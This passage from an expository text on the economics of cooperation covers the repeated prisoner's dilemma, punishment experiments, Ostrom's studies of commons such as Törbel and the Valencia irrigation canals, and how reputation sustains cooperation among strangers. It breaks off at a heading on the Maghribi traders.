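The argument fails if the players know which round will be the last. In the last of ten rounds, cooperating can't encourage any later cooperation, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two selfish players who both reason this way, and know that the other does, never cooperate.

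Mistakes cause a different problem, because under the harsh rule a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each player slips in one round out of a hundred, cooperation will last about 50 rounds on average, even if the relationship could have gone on much longer.

A milder form of retaliation became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Entrants submitted programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. As Axelrod recounts on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won the first tournament. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat also won the second, larger tournament, which had 62 entries from experts and computer hobbyists.

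In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued that this kind of reciprocity can start with only a small cluster of reciprocators among defectors, and can resist invasion once established. In the game above, a tit-for-tat player earns 10 with another reciprocator and 4 with a defector, while defectors earn 5 with each other. A few reciprocators in a large population of defectors will therefore do better than the defectors if more than one in six of their dealings are with other reciprocators.

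Later work made tit-for-tat look less special. It can never outscore the opponent it is playing, so it wins tournaments only by scoring well with many cooperative partners. Its ranking therefore depends on who else enters. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Somebody entered it in the second, and it finished 24th because other programs exploited it.

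Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections. Each then averages 1.5 points a round instead of 2. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. As long as mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the long-run average is 1.5, the same as if both players chose each move by tossing a coin.

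The remedy is to forgive some defections. A player who always defects against someone who forgives a share g of defections averages 3g + (1 − g) = 1 + 2g points a round. That is less than the 2 points from cooperating as long as g is below one half, so players can forgive almost half of all defections without making constant defection the better choice. In simulations from the early 1990s in which players sometimes made mistakes, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that a forgiving version of tit-for-tat displaced the original. These doubts therefore defeat the case for the original program but not the case for reciprocity in general.

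### Who will do the punishing?

Retaliation can also work in a larger group. Suppose the ten hotels on the beach agree that if one stops treating its sewage, all the others will stop too. A hotel that cheats earns 9 for one season and nothing afterwards, instead of 7 every season. Cheating is more profitable only if δ is below 2/9, so in theory the hotels can sustain cooperation more easily than the two academics.

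But the hotels can carry out this threat only by ruining the beach for everyone, including the nine that kept the agreement. They can also easily be led to carry it out by accident. If each treatment plant breaks down one month in a hundred, and the neighbours mistake a breakdown for cheating, the agreement will last about ten months on average.

It would be better to punish only the offender, for instance by refusing to refer guests to that hotel. But the owner who confronts the polluter spends time and incurs ill will, while all ten hotels get the cleaner sea. An owner who treats the sewage but leaves the confrontation to others is a second-order free rider. Such owners do better than those who both treat and punish, and if everyone copies them, nobody punishes and treating sewage is no longer worthwhile.

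In 1986 Axelrod proposed a metanorm as a solution, meaning a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) describes the simulation behind it and tests it again. Each of 20 agents gets four chances to defect per generation. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the offender loses 9. Agents differ in boldness (the risk of detection they will accept) and vengefulness (their readiness to punish). The most successful agents leave the most copies of themselves.

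When agents can punish only defectors, those who punish bear a loss while everyone shares the benefit, so vengefulness declines, boldness rises and the norm collapses. Axelrod then let agents also punish anyone who saw a defection and did nothing, with the same loss to the punisher and the same penalty for the punished. He ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and the norm became established every time.

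Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's metanorms model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once agents become timid, they defect only when few others are likely to see. A witness who fails to punish a defection is then unlikely to be seen and punished for it, so agents do better by letting defections pass. Vengefulness gradually declines and boldness returns. Surprisingly, raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm last, because more frequent defections gave agents more chances to punish witnesses who had let a defection pass.

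The original payoffs were also extreme. An agent could gain 3 points per round by defecting, but the penalties for failing to punish others could in principle add up to 3,078. When Galan and Izquierdo cut these penalties to a tenth, along with the points an agent lost by imposing them, the norm soon collapsed. They think the smaller values are more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but rarely at those who didn't grumble.

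*The evolution of metanorms*, by another team, repeats and extends the simulation and generally supports Axelrod. Metanorms can evidently sustain a norm for a while, but whether they last depends on details of the simulation that nobody has a strong reason to set one way or the other. Observing whether people punish when they have the chance is more informative.

### Paying to punish

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports on a game that 112 students played in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could keep them or put some into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so a contributor lost 0.6 on every token while the group gained 0.6. Each player earned 32 tokens if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

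The students played ten rounds in this form and ten with a second stage, in which they saw what each group member had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while the computer reshuffled the others after each round.

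Everyone knew that there would be exactly ten rounds. A selfish player would therefore never punish anyone in the last round, and by the same backward reasoning as before, selfish players would never punish or contribute at all. The students behaved quite differently. These are their average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
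|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible and fell as soon as it ended. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed everything they had. Punishment was harsher the further a player fell below the average of the others. In fixed groups, players 14 or more tokens below that average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two-thirds of their earnings.

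In a fixed group, punishing might be an investment, because the offender may contribute more next time. This hardly explains punishment in the reshuffled groups. Sigmund (2007) makes this point about a version in which players knew they would never meet again, so only other people would benefit if punishment turned a defector into a cooperator. Fehr and Gächter's follow-up, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003), traces the punishment to anger at defectors.

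Anger avoids the second-order problem because people who enjoy punishing, or can't help it, don't need a material reason to do it. Only some members of a group have to be like this. Selfish players who expect punishment then have a reason to contribute, and people who cooperate as long as others do can keep cooperating.

### Moving to the group with fines

Fehr and Gächter's students could not choose whether to play with punishment. People who can choose might avoid it, just as companies leave places with strict rules. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach that tested this on 84 people in seven groups of 12.

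At the start of each of 30 rounds, players chose between two communities. Each community had a joint project and shared the proceeds equally among its members. One community had no sanctions. In the other, a player could spend 1 token to take 3 tokens from another member or to give another member 1 token.

At first, only 36.9% of players chose the community with sanctions. They contributed more than players in the other community (12.7 tokens out of 20, compared with 7.3), but they punished so heavily that they earned less (38.1, compared with 44.4). But from the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other one, and players moved accordingly. In the last round, 92.9% were in the community with sanctions and contributed 19.4 tokens on average. The few who remained in the other community contributed nothing.

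The second-order problem shrank but did not disappear. High contributors who left the punishing to others always earned more than those who punished. Once nearly everyone contributed, there was little left to punish, and by the end this gap in earnings was under 2%. The players who punished in the first rounds bore most of the burden. About 13% of all players contributed a lot and punished low contributors from the start. Most of those who arrived later also began punishing as soon as they joined, although they did not have to.

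Gürerk's later experiments separated fines from rewards. A community that could only punish did as well as the original, but in one that could only reward, contributions fell to low levels. Players rewarded people who were already contributing, which did little to change how the rest behaved. When new players could read how earlier ones had fared, more of them joined the community with punishment from the start, and they lost less to fines.

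*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich, the results met all the criteria set in advance. In Oxford, only 63.9% of players chose the community with sanctions in the last round. In both Oxford and Warsaw, that community contributed far more, but its members did not earn significantly more, because punishment used up much of the gain. Most players in every city chose sanctions in the first round, so the initial reluctance in the original experiment may have been peculiar to its players.

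These players moved towards strict rules, whereas the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts that competition will favour lax ones. The experiment's design explains much of the difference. Each community kept the proceeds of its own project, so a free rider had to join the contributors, and risk their fines, to share those proceeds. That is close to Tiebout's assumption that one town's services do not affect another. If both communities had shared one project, as hotels share a sea, the free riders could have stayed where they were and collected the same return without risking a fine. So the experiment shows that groups with sanctions can win a competition for members when only their own members share the benefits of cooperation.

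### Punishing the people who contribute

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. A player could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another player, who did not learn who had punished them.

Students in every city punished people who contributed less than they did, and the severity was fairly similar across cities. In some cities, they also punished people who contributed as much as they did or more. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, but in Muscat and Athens students punished high contributors about as much as low ones. The cities below are ordered from least to most antisocial punishment, and the figures are average contributions out of 20 tokens.

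| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The students in those five cities would have been better off without it, since every act of punishment destroyed tokens.

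Revenge is one likely reason. Players who had just been punished were more likely to punish high contributors in the next round. They couldn't know who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also consider other motives, such as resentment of people whose generosity makes the rest look bad. The behaviour isn't limited to students. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports on bargaining and punishment games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, and people in several of these populations were willing to pay to punish excessive generosity.

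Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal sanctions and formal law complement each other. If so, the case for replacing a regulator with peers is weaker, because peer punishment would work worst where the state is weakest. Sixteen groups of students are weak evidence for this, though, and the correlation could also arise because people who readily cooperate build better courts.

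The experiments show that a group can enforce a costly norm without an outside regulator, even when the people who punish gain nothing personally by it. The group may have to accept losses at first, and its members may punish people who keep the norm. But these players were anonymous, could not discuss what anyone owed, and could fine whomever they liked without giving a reason. Neighbours who share a fishing ground or an irrigation channel can agree on what counts as an offence before they fine anyone.

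## How do some communities keep a commons without the state?

Fishing grounds, irrigation channels and village pastures are common-pool resources, meaning it is hard to exclude users and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Free riders in the punishment experiments only failed to contribute to a joint project, but users of a commons are tempted to take too much, and the resource may never recover.

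### Hardin's herdsmen

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) asked readers of *The Tragedy of the Commons* to picture a pasture open to all. For centuries, war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals low enough for the grass to recover. Once life becomes more settled, each herdsman considers adding another animal to his herd.

1. He will keep all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counts as a gain of nearly 1.
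2. The extra animal damages the pasture, but all the herdsmen share the damage, so he bears only a fraction of it.
3. He therefore gains on balance, and adds the animal.
4. The others reason in the same way, about this animal and the next, until they have ruined the pasture.

The herdsmen are in the same position as the ten hotels, as long as an extra animal does more damage than it earns. (Hardin sets both at 1, but then the group as a whole would break even.)

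Hardin was mainly writing about population growth, and he had no faith in appeals to conscience. He argued that people who respond to a plea for smaller families will leave fewer descendants than those who ignore it, so over many generations the plea will breed conscience out of the population. He thought such appeals would have the same effect in any commons. The same kind of selection drove the principled hotels off the beach.

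Hardin offered two remedies. A pasture can become private property, so that an owner who overgrazes it bears all the damage. Nobody can fence off the air or a river, so pollution calls for laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. Hardin called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. He admitted that the officials in charge would need watching too. Beryl Crowe replied in 1969 that this was the weak point. Crowe argued that after a public outcry creates an agency, the public loses interest, and the industry the agency was supposed to control gradually takes it over and even supplies its staff.

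### A pasture with members

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) objected that people had treated Hardin's pasture as a model of every commons. The pasture is open access, meaning that anyone may use it and nobody makes rules for it. Many real commons have a known list of members, rules about who may take what, and guards. Hardin largely accepted the point thirty years after he first described the pasture, when he wrote that his worst mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".

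One of Ostrom's main cases is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting studied. Its residents set up an association in 1483 to regulate the high summer pastures, the forests and the waste land. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not get grazing rights. Under a rule from 1517, no citizen could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed during the winter. Winter hay came from private meadows in the valley, which were hard to expand, so the rule limited how far each herd could grow. Netting found the rule still in force more than four centuries later.

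The rule is also easy to enforce. In summer, herdsmen look after all the cows together and make cheese from the milk. Each family's share of the cheese depends on how many cows it sent, so somebody has to count the cows anyway. A local official fined anyone who exceeded their quota, and the official kept half the fine. When the villagers harvest timber, a forester marks the trees that are ready for felling, teams from the eligible households cut them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles, and a lottery decides who gets which pile. A team that makes one pile bigger can't be sure of getting it.

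Törbel is evidence against the idea that private property is the only way to prevent overuse. Its people have owned their gardens, grain plots and hay meadows privately for centuries, so they understood private ownership and chose not to extend it to the high pasture. Netting thinks common ownership suits land that has a low, unreliable yield per hectare and has to be used in large tracts. Ostrom gives the example of two herders who divide a meadow in half. If the rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year, each herder will have too little grass in one year and more than the animals can eat in the other. Sharing the whole meadow insures both herders against such shortages at no cost.

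She also argues against relying on the state, because a regulator may not know who is overusing the commons. Suppose two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze, while a lone overgrazer earns 11 and leaves the other with −1. A regulator who fines every overgrazer 2, and nobody else, makes restraint the better choice. Now suppose the regulator wrongly fines 30% of the herders who show restraint and misses 30% of those who overgraze. When the other herder shows restraint, restraint yields 9.4 on average and overgrazing 9.6. Both therefore overgraze, are usually fined and end up with an average of −1.4 each, which is worse than having no regulator. With this fine, the regulator has to be right more than 75% of the time. A fine of 10 would lower the threshold to 55%, but herders fined by mistake would then lose 10. Herders who see one another's animals every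 day will often make fewer mistakes than an official in the capital.

### Watching the water

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared irrigation water for at least 550 years and probably close to a thousand. Rain is scarce and the river unreliable, so stealing water at the right moment could save a season's crop.

On most of the canals the farmers take turns, from the head of the channel to its tail. When the water arrives, a farmer may use as much as the crops need but may not waste any. A farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next round. The next in line is usually standing nearby, keen to start, and so sees whether the current user takes too long. The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, who must farm land on that canal himself and who appoints guards. On Thursday mornings these officers sit as a court outside the cathedral, where they hear disputes in public,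 without lawyers, and decide on the spot. The officer whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

Records from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system, show how well people obeyed. Guards and farmers brought 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 such thefts, which is less than 1% of the 25,000 chances. The guards will have missed some, but even if they missed three out of four, the rate would be only about 3%. The fines were usually a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again.

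This is hard to explain with the simple theory of deterrence, in which a small fine cannot stop a theft that might save a harvest. Ostrom thinks most farmers were willing to obey as long as most others did. Offenders learned from a small fine that somebody was watching, and everybody else learned that cheats were not free to take advantage of them.

### Eight design principles

The detailed rules in these places have little in common, so Ostrom looked for more general features that the long-lived cases shared. She found eight and called them design principles. Each deals with a particular way a commons can fail.

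1. Clear boundaries. People who limit their own catch gain nothing if strangers take what they leave. The group therefore has to settle who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. Rules that suit the place, and burdens that match benefits. Alicante has had a dam since 1594 and can tell farmers how much water is in store, so they can buy it by the hour at an auction. Valencia had no such store for most of its history, and its farmers took turns. In all the Spanish systems, those who get the most water pay the most towards guards and upkeep, which makes it harder for anyone to complain of paying for a neighbour's crop.
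3. A say for the users. A rule that was right for one century can be wrong for the next, and the people who use the resource notice first. Most of them must be able to take part in changing it.
4. Monitors who answer to the users. Guards may be lazy or take bribes. If the users are the guards, or can dismiss them, the guards have a reason to do the job properly.
5. Graduated sanctions. A harsh penalty for someone who broke a rule once, in desperation, breeds resentment. Penalties therefore start low and rise for repeat offenders. In some Japanese villages they could end in banishment.
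6. Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes. Even a simple rule is open to argument. If each household must send one person for a day to clean the canal, can it send a child? Unless somebody decides, every household will soon be sending children.
7. Freedom to organise. If the government does not recognise the users' right to make rules, anyone who dislikes a rule can appeal over their heads.
8. Nested layers, for resources that belong to a larger system. Farmers on a side channel can arrange their own turns, but cannot control how much the channels upstream take. That needs a body in which all the channels have a voice. Overgrazing was rare in the Swiss Alps, and one of the situations in which it did occur was where several villages used the same pasture with no rules above the level of the village.

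The principles also reduce the problem of second-order free riders, because in these cases people often benefited from watching and punishing. The Törbel official kept half of each fine, and Japanese guards drank the sake they collected from offenders. A farmer waiting for water can watch his neighbour without extra effort. People who obey only if enough others do also have a reason to watch, because they need to know how many are obeying.

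Compliance did not have to be perfect either. During the depression of the 1930s, most people in one Japanese village stole wood from the common forest at night, and nearly all of them knew about the others. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and thought the problem would pass. The thieves took only what they desperately needed, and the forest survived. The harsh rule from the repeated prisoner's dilemma would have ended cooperation for good after the first theft.

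Some premises of the race-to-the-bottom argument still hold in Törbel. A farmer who leaves a cow at home gives up the cheese it would have provided, and most of the grass it would have eaten benefits other people's cows. But a rival who cares less about the pasture can't take that farmer's place, because outsiders have no grazing rights and villagers can graze only as many cows as their own hay can feed through the winter. The villagers can also hold one another to limits through votes, counts and fines. A race to the bottom requires that entry be open and that no one can enforce a limit, and the village has eliminated both conditions.

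### A rota that held and a limit that failed

Two fishing communities show what happens when a group has only some of these rules. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s. Their cooperative spent more than ten years working out a solution. Each September it lists every licensed fisher and every fishing site, spaced far enough apart that one net doesn't block the fish from the next. The fishers draw lots for a starting site. Until January they move one site east each day, and after that one site west, which gives everyone an equal chance at the good sites. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will arrive early and find any trespasser. The fishers settled the few offences in the coffeehouse.

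Alanya is a favourite example of self-government, but Ostrom rates it as fragile. The rota settles who fishes where and does not limit how many people fish. If many more boats arrived, the turns would still be fair while the catch shrank.

That is roughly what happened at Mawelle, a village in Sri Lanka that the anthropologist Paul Alexander studied around 1971. Its fishers used beach seines, half-mile nets that a crew of at least eight hauls in from the shore. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the fishers used them in a fixed sequence. The sequence was complicated because one side of the beach produced the biggest catches and the first haul of the day fetched the best price. The village had three murders in two years, but in that time Alexander never saw a dispute over whose turn it was.

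The rota did not limit the number of nets, and it guaranteed every new net a turn. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a man who owned one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited it jointly, they would get 1/320 each. If one son instead earned a share by helping to build a new net, there would be 168 shares and each son would have a whole one. A new net added almost no fish to the total catch, so nearly all of the sons' gain came from other families, which made building nets a social dilemma.

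The village registered 32 nets in 1933, when a new law froze the number, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then pushed up the price of fresh fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. A petition from the fishers slowed the growth for almost twenty years, until a local businessman persuaded a member of parliament to let him add more. A rival did the same through the other party, and between them they added 24 nets.

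The established fishers tried to shut them out. One family owned shares in both net 1, the first in the sequence, and net 84, the last of the old nets. When net 84's turn came, the family launched net 1 instead, which restarted the cycle before any of the new nets could enter the water. This worked until 1966, when both sides launched at once and fought at sea. Police arrived and stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971 the average net was used only seven times a year, on a beach where 20 to 30 nets would have been enough.

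The fishers of Mawelle understood the problem and wanted a limit. They lacked the power to keep anyone out, and the state used its power to help the people who were breaking the limit. Ostrom concedes that private ownership may have been the only arrangement that could last on that coast. In many nearby villages, a single owner bought up all the nets and hired the fishers as labourers.

### How well do the principles hold up?

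Ostrom compared her cases and found that the robust ones met all the principles that applied to them, while no failed case met more than three. The result for the robust cases does not test the principles, because she had drawn the principles from robust cases. The failed cases are better evidence, but there were only a few.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) carried out the largest early test of Ostrom's design principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and rated each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Most of the criticism came from theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33, compared with 3.85 for detailed case studies.

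They then took 77 cases from those studies and checked, for each principle, whether the community met it and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. A case supports a principle if the community met it and succeeded, or didn't meet it and failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The association was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except nested layers, which narrowly missed it. The evidence was stronger for clear limits on who may use a resource than for clear limits on the resource itself.

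Studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles were slightly more supportive of them on average than studies that did (3.97 against 3.60). The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that researchers found support because they were looking for it. A more serious problem is that many cases lacked information on several of the principles, so Cox and colleagues had to test each one separately and could not say which combinations matter. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues studied combinations in 2016, using 69 cases from fisheries, forests and irrigation. They found that rules that fit local conditions, and burdens in proportion to benefits, mattered for success in all three. Limits on membership mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for those that don't.

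Neither review can show that the principles cause success. Villagers who already trust one another may find it easier both to hold meetings and to leave grass for their neighbours' cows. Experiments can separate the effect of the principles from the effect of existing trust, at least on a small scale.

### Talking and fining

In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published a series of experiments with groups of eight. In the version with the strongest temptation, each player had 25 tokens a round to divide between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared pool. The pool paid well at first, but every further token lowered the return on all the others. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool. Selfish players would put in a total of 64 and lose about 60% of the extra money the pool could have earned them.

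The experimenters varied whether players could talk and whether they could pay a fee to fine someone. The figures below are the groups' average gains from the pool, as a share of the maximum possible.

| | Before fines and fees | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, and fines the group chose to have | 93% | 90% |

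Talking helped more than fines did, even though nothing the players said was binding. Fines without talk did more harm than good because the players spent so much on fining one another. Groups that agreed on a target and chose their own fines did best. Only a handful of groups did this, and groups that vote for fines may be more cooperative to begin with, so the 90% figure probably overstates the effect of the fines themselves.

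In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, punishment worked well without communication. One likely reason for the difference is that players in that game can easily see that the right choice is to contribute everything. In this game the best total was 36 tokens out of 200, and players who cannot talk have no way to agree on that number or on who has exceeded their share. Fishers and farmers usually also need to agree on a total and on each person's share.

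In 2010, Marco Janssen and colleagues tested a more realistic commons. Players in groups of five moved around a shared screen and collected tokens in real time. An empty square was more likely to refill if the squares around it were full, so a group that cleared the screen quickly had nothing left to harvest. Players again paid to punish one another when they could, but punishment did not increase the harvest unless they could also talk, by text message. The players were strangers and had no courts, so discussion itself seems to be part of why village meetings work, however much the villagers already trust one another.

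### Survivors, insiders and outsiders

Törbel and Valencia are not evidence that communities usually succeed. Ostrom chose them because they had lasted, and she says that her cases are not a random sample. Villages that destroyed their pastures in the fifteenth century left fewer records for anthropologists to study. The failed cases she studied and the later reviews partly correct for this, since they allow successes to be compared with failures. The evidence is therefore good on what helps communities succeed, but it does not establish what proportion of them do.

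The successful groups were also small and settled by modern standards. Ostrom limited her study to resources within one country that served between 50 and 15,000 people, most of whom depended heavily on those resources. In the long-lived cases, people farmed the same land all their lives and expected their grandchildren to farm it too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this corresponds to a continuation probability close to 1. The same rules would be harder to sustain where people come and go.

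Keeping outsiders off the pasture helped to save it, but it also kept landless newcomers poor. In the Swiss villages, it was men who inherited the grazing rights. Defenders can reply that an open pasture would soon have fed nobody. That justifies having some limit, but not giving the places to the descendants of whoever got there first. Researchers have written little about the people a commons excludes, partly by design. Ostrom left out cases where users could do major harm to outsiders, for example by polluting their water or forming a cartel to raise prices, though a group with clear boundaries, good monitors and graduated fines could run a very effective cartel.

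### Many centres of decision

A larger commons can have several authorities instead of one large one. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout (the economist who wrote about competing towns) and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" for government by many decision-making centres that can each make some of their own rules. The idea came from a study of American cities, but the groundwater under Los Angeles is a good example.

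By the middle of the twentieth century, cities, companies and farmers there were pumping out more water than the rain put back. Near the coast, seawater was seeping in, and it could eventually have ruined whole basins. Replacing the storage provided by just one basin would have cost about $3 billion at 1980s prices. The pumpers in three basins formed associations to discuss the problem, used the courts to negotiate and set limits on pumping, and created a public district to refill two of the basins. No single body controlled all this, and the arrangements were still working when Ostrom wrote, 30 to 40 years later.

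People in the Mojave Desert, north-east of the city, had the same courts and laws, but there a single agency tried to settle everyone's water rights across a huge region with many separate basins. It sued in 1966, before large and small pumpers had agreed whether the whole region was short of water. The dispute led to recall elections and front-page stories, the agency suspended the lawsuit in 1974, and by 1990 nobody had limited the pumping. Access to courts was not enough, and it helped to start with groups small enough to agree on what the problem was.

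### What the state still does

Törbel has written statutes, elected officials, quotas and fines, and its herders probably live under more rules about cows than a regulator would impose. It is therefore not evidence that people can do without rules, and it fits Hardin's phrase about mutual coercion rather well. Hardin and Ostrom disagree about who can do the coercing, and her cases show that the users themselves sometimes can. Those cases support regulation that a group makes and enforces for itself, but they don't suggest that a pasture will stay in good condition if nobody regulates it.

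The state also usually plays some part. The Alanya fishers deposit their list of sites with the mayor and the police every year, and a national law gives cooperatives like theirs some authority over local arrangements. The Los Angeles pumpers needed judges to make their agreements binding. One of the eight principles is that the government must let the users organise. A critic could say that these communities aren't really governing themselves, because they rely on the state's power.

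This is partly true, but a government needs to know much less to recognise a group's rules than to write them. The judge in Los Angeles did not have to know how much water each basin could spare, and the mayor of Alanya does not have to know where the fish are. The need for recognition is still a problem for the theory, because it means that a hostile or careless government can destroy a working commons.

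Nepal is the clearest example. Many villages there looked after their own woods and kept outsiders and greedy neighbours in check until 1957, when the government nationalised the country's forests to protect them. Once the state owned the trees, villagers felt they had lost control of them and began to cut as much as they could. The law had turned a managed commons into something close to open access. In 1978 the government began to return forests to the villages, with encouraging results for replanting.

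## Do norms hold among strangers and in large systems?

Villagers who share a wood can usually recognise anyone they catch cutting too much of it. A merchant at a medieval fair often traded with people he might never see again, and an internet provider depends on thousands of networks run by strangers. If a stranger cheats, the victim may have no chance to retaliate, and other people may never hear of it.

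The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the larger a group is, the less it will do for its common interest. Suppose an industry can win a tariff worth $1 million by spending $50,000 on lobbying. If ten equal firms share the gain, each gets $100,000, so any one of them would profit even if it paid the whole bill. If 1,000 firms share it, each gets $1,000, so none will pay the bill alone. Olson thought large groups therefore need compulsion, or a benefit reserved for contributors, such as insurance that only union members can buy.

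Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, object that this holds only if members have to divide the benefit. A lighthouse serves a thousand ships as well as ten, and a busier port is more likely to have one owner whose fleet is large enough to justify building it alone. So large groups can provide some things more easily than small ones. But an owner who can build a lighthouse does not protect merchants from partners who disappear with their goods.

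### Distrust that spreads

Suppose 100 traders pair off at random each round to play the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. If only the victim retaliates, a cheat gains 1 point now and loses 1 each time the same two traders meet again, which happens about once in 99 rounds. Cooperation then requires a continuation probability of at least 0.99, compared with 1/2 when the same two traders always deal with each other.

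The economist Michihiro Kandori found in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can do better than this even if its members know only their own experience. The threat is contagion, in which anyone who meets a defector defects on every later partner, and those partners do the same. The number of defectors nearly doubles each round until it includes almost everyone, which takes about ten rounds among 100 traders. By then, almost everyone the original cheat meets will defect, though most of them have never heard of the first offence.

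The size of the population matters little, because 100 times as many traders add only about seven doublings. The table shows the lowest continuation probability at which cheating is unprofitable. The last column is for the case where every trader has a record that others can see.

| Number of traders | Only the victim retaliates | Distrust spreads | Everyone can see a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
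| 100 | 0.99 | about 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | about 0.95 | 0.5 |

Under contagion, a single mistake can destroy cooperation. If each of the 100 traders defects by accident in one deal out of a thousand, somebody will slip after about ten rounds on average, and cooperation will be gone ten rounds later. The threat may also fail to be credible, because a trader who has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes how Glenn Ellison fixed both problems in 1994 with milder versions in which cooperation periodically restarts. These versions work if mistakes are rare enough for the size of the population.

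Contagion can't sustain cooperation if a few people always defect. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that if each player has even a tiny fixed chance of being one of them, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population fall almost to the level of mutual defection. Players can't tell a population with 50 constant defectors from one with 51, so an ordinary player who joins the defectors changes almost nothing. Recognising partners doesn't help if players seldom meet the same one twice. In any real population of strangers some people will always defect, so contagion is a poor explanation of how strangers cooperate.

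### What a record has to show

Kandori's second and more useful result is that cooperation becomes much more robust if each party carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes according to known rules. In a simple version, everyone starts with a good record. Two traders cooperate if both have good records, and otherwise both defect. A trader who defects when both records are good gets a permanently bad record. That trader gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round, whoever the partner is, so the threshold stays at 1/2 in a population of any size.

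This works only if the record distinguishes cheating from punishing a cheat. Suppose it lists only how often each trader has defected. To deter cheating, each extra defection on the list must reduce a trader's later payoffs by more than 1 point. But cooperating with a known cheat loses an honest trader only 1 point, so the trader would rather cooperate than add a defection to their own record, and the cheat goes unpunished. Wolitzky suggests punishing cheats by refusing to trade with them. A refusal can't be mistaken for cheating on the record, and nobody is tempted to refuse a good partner.

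### The Maghribi traders

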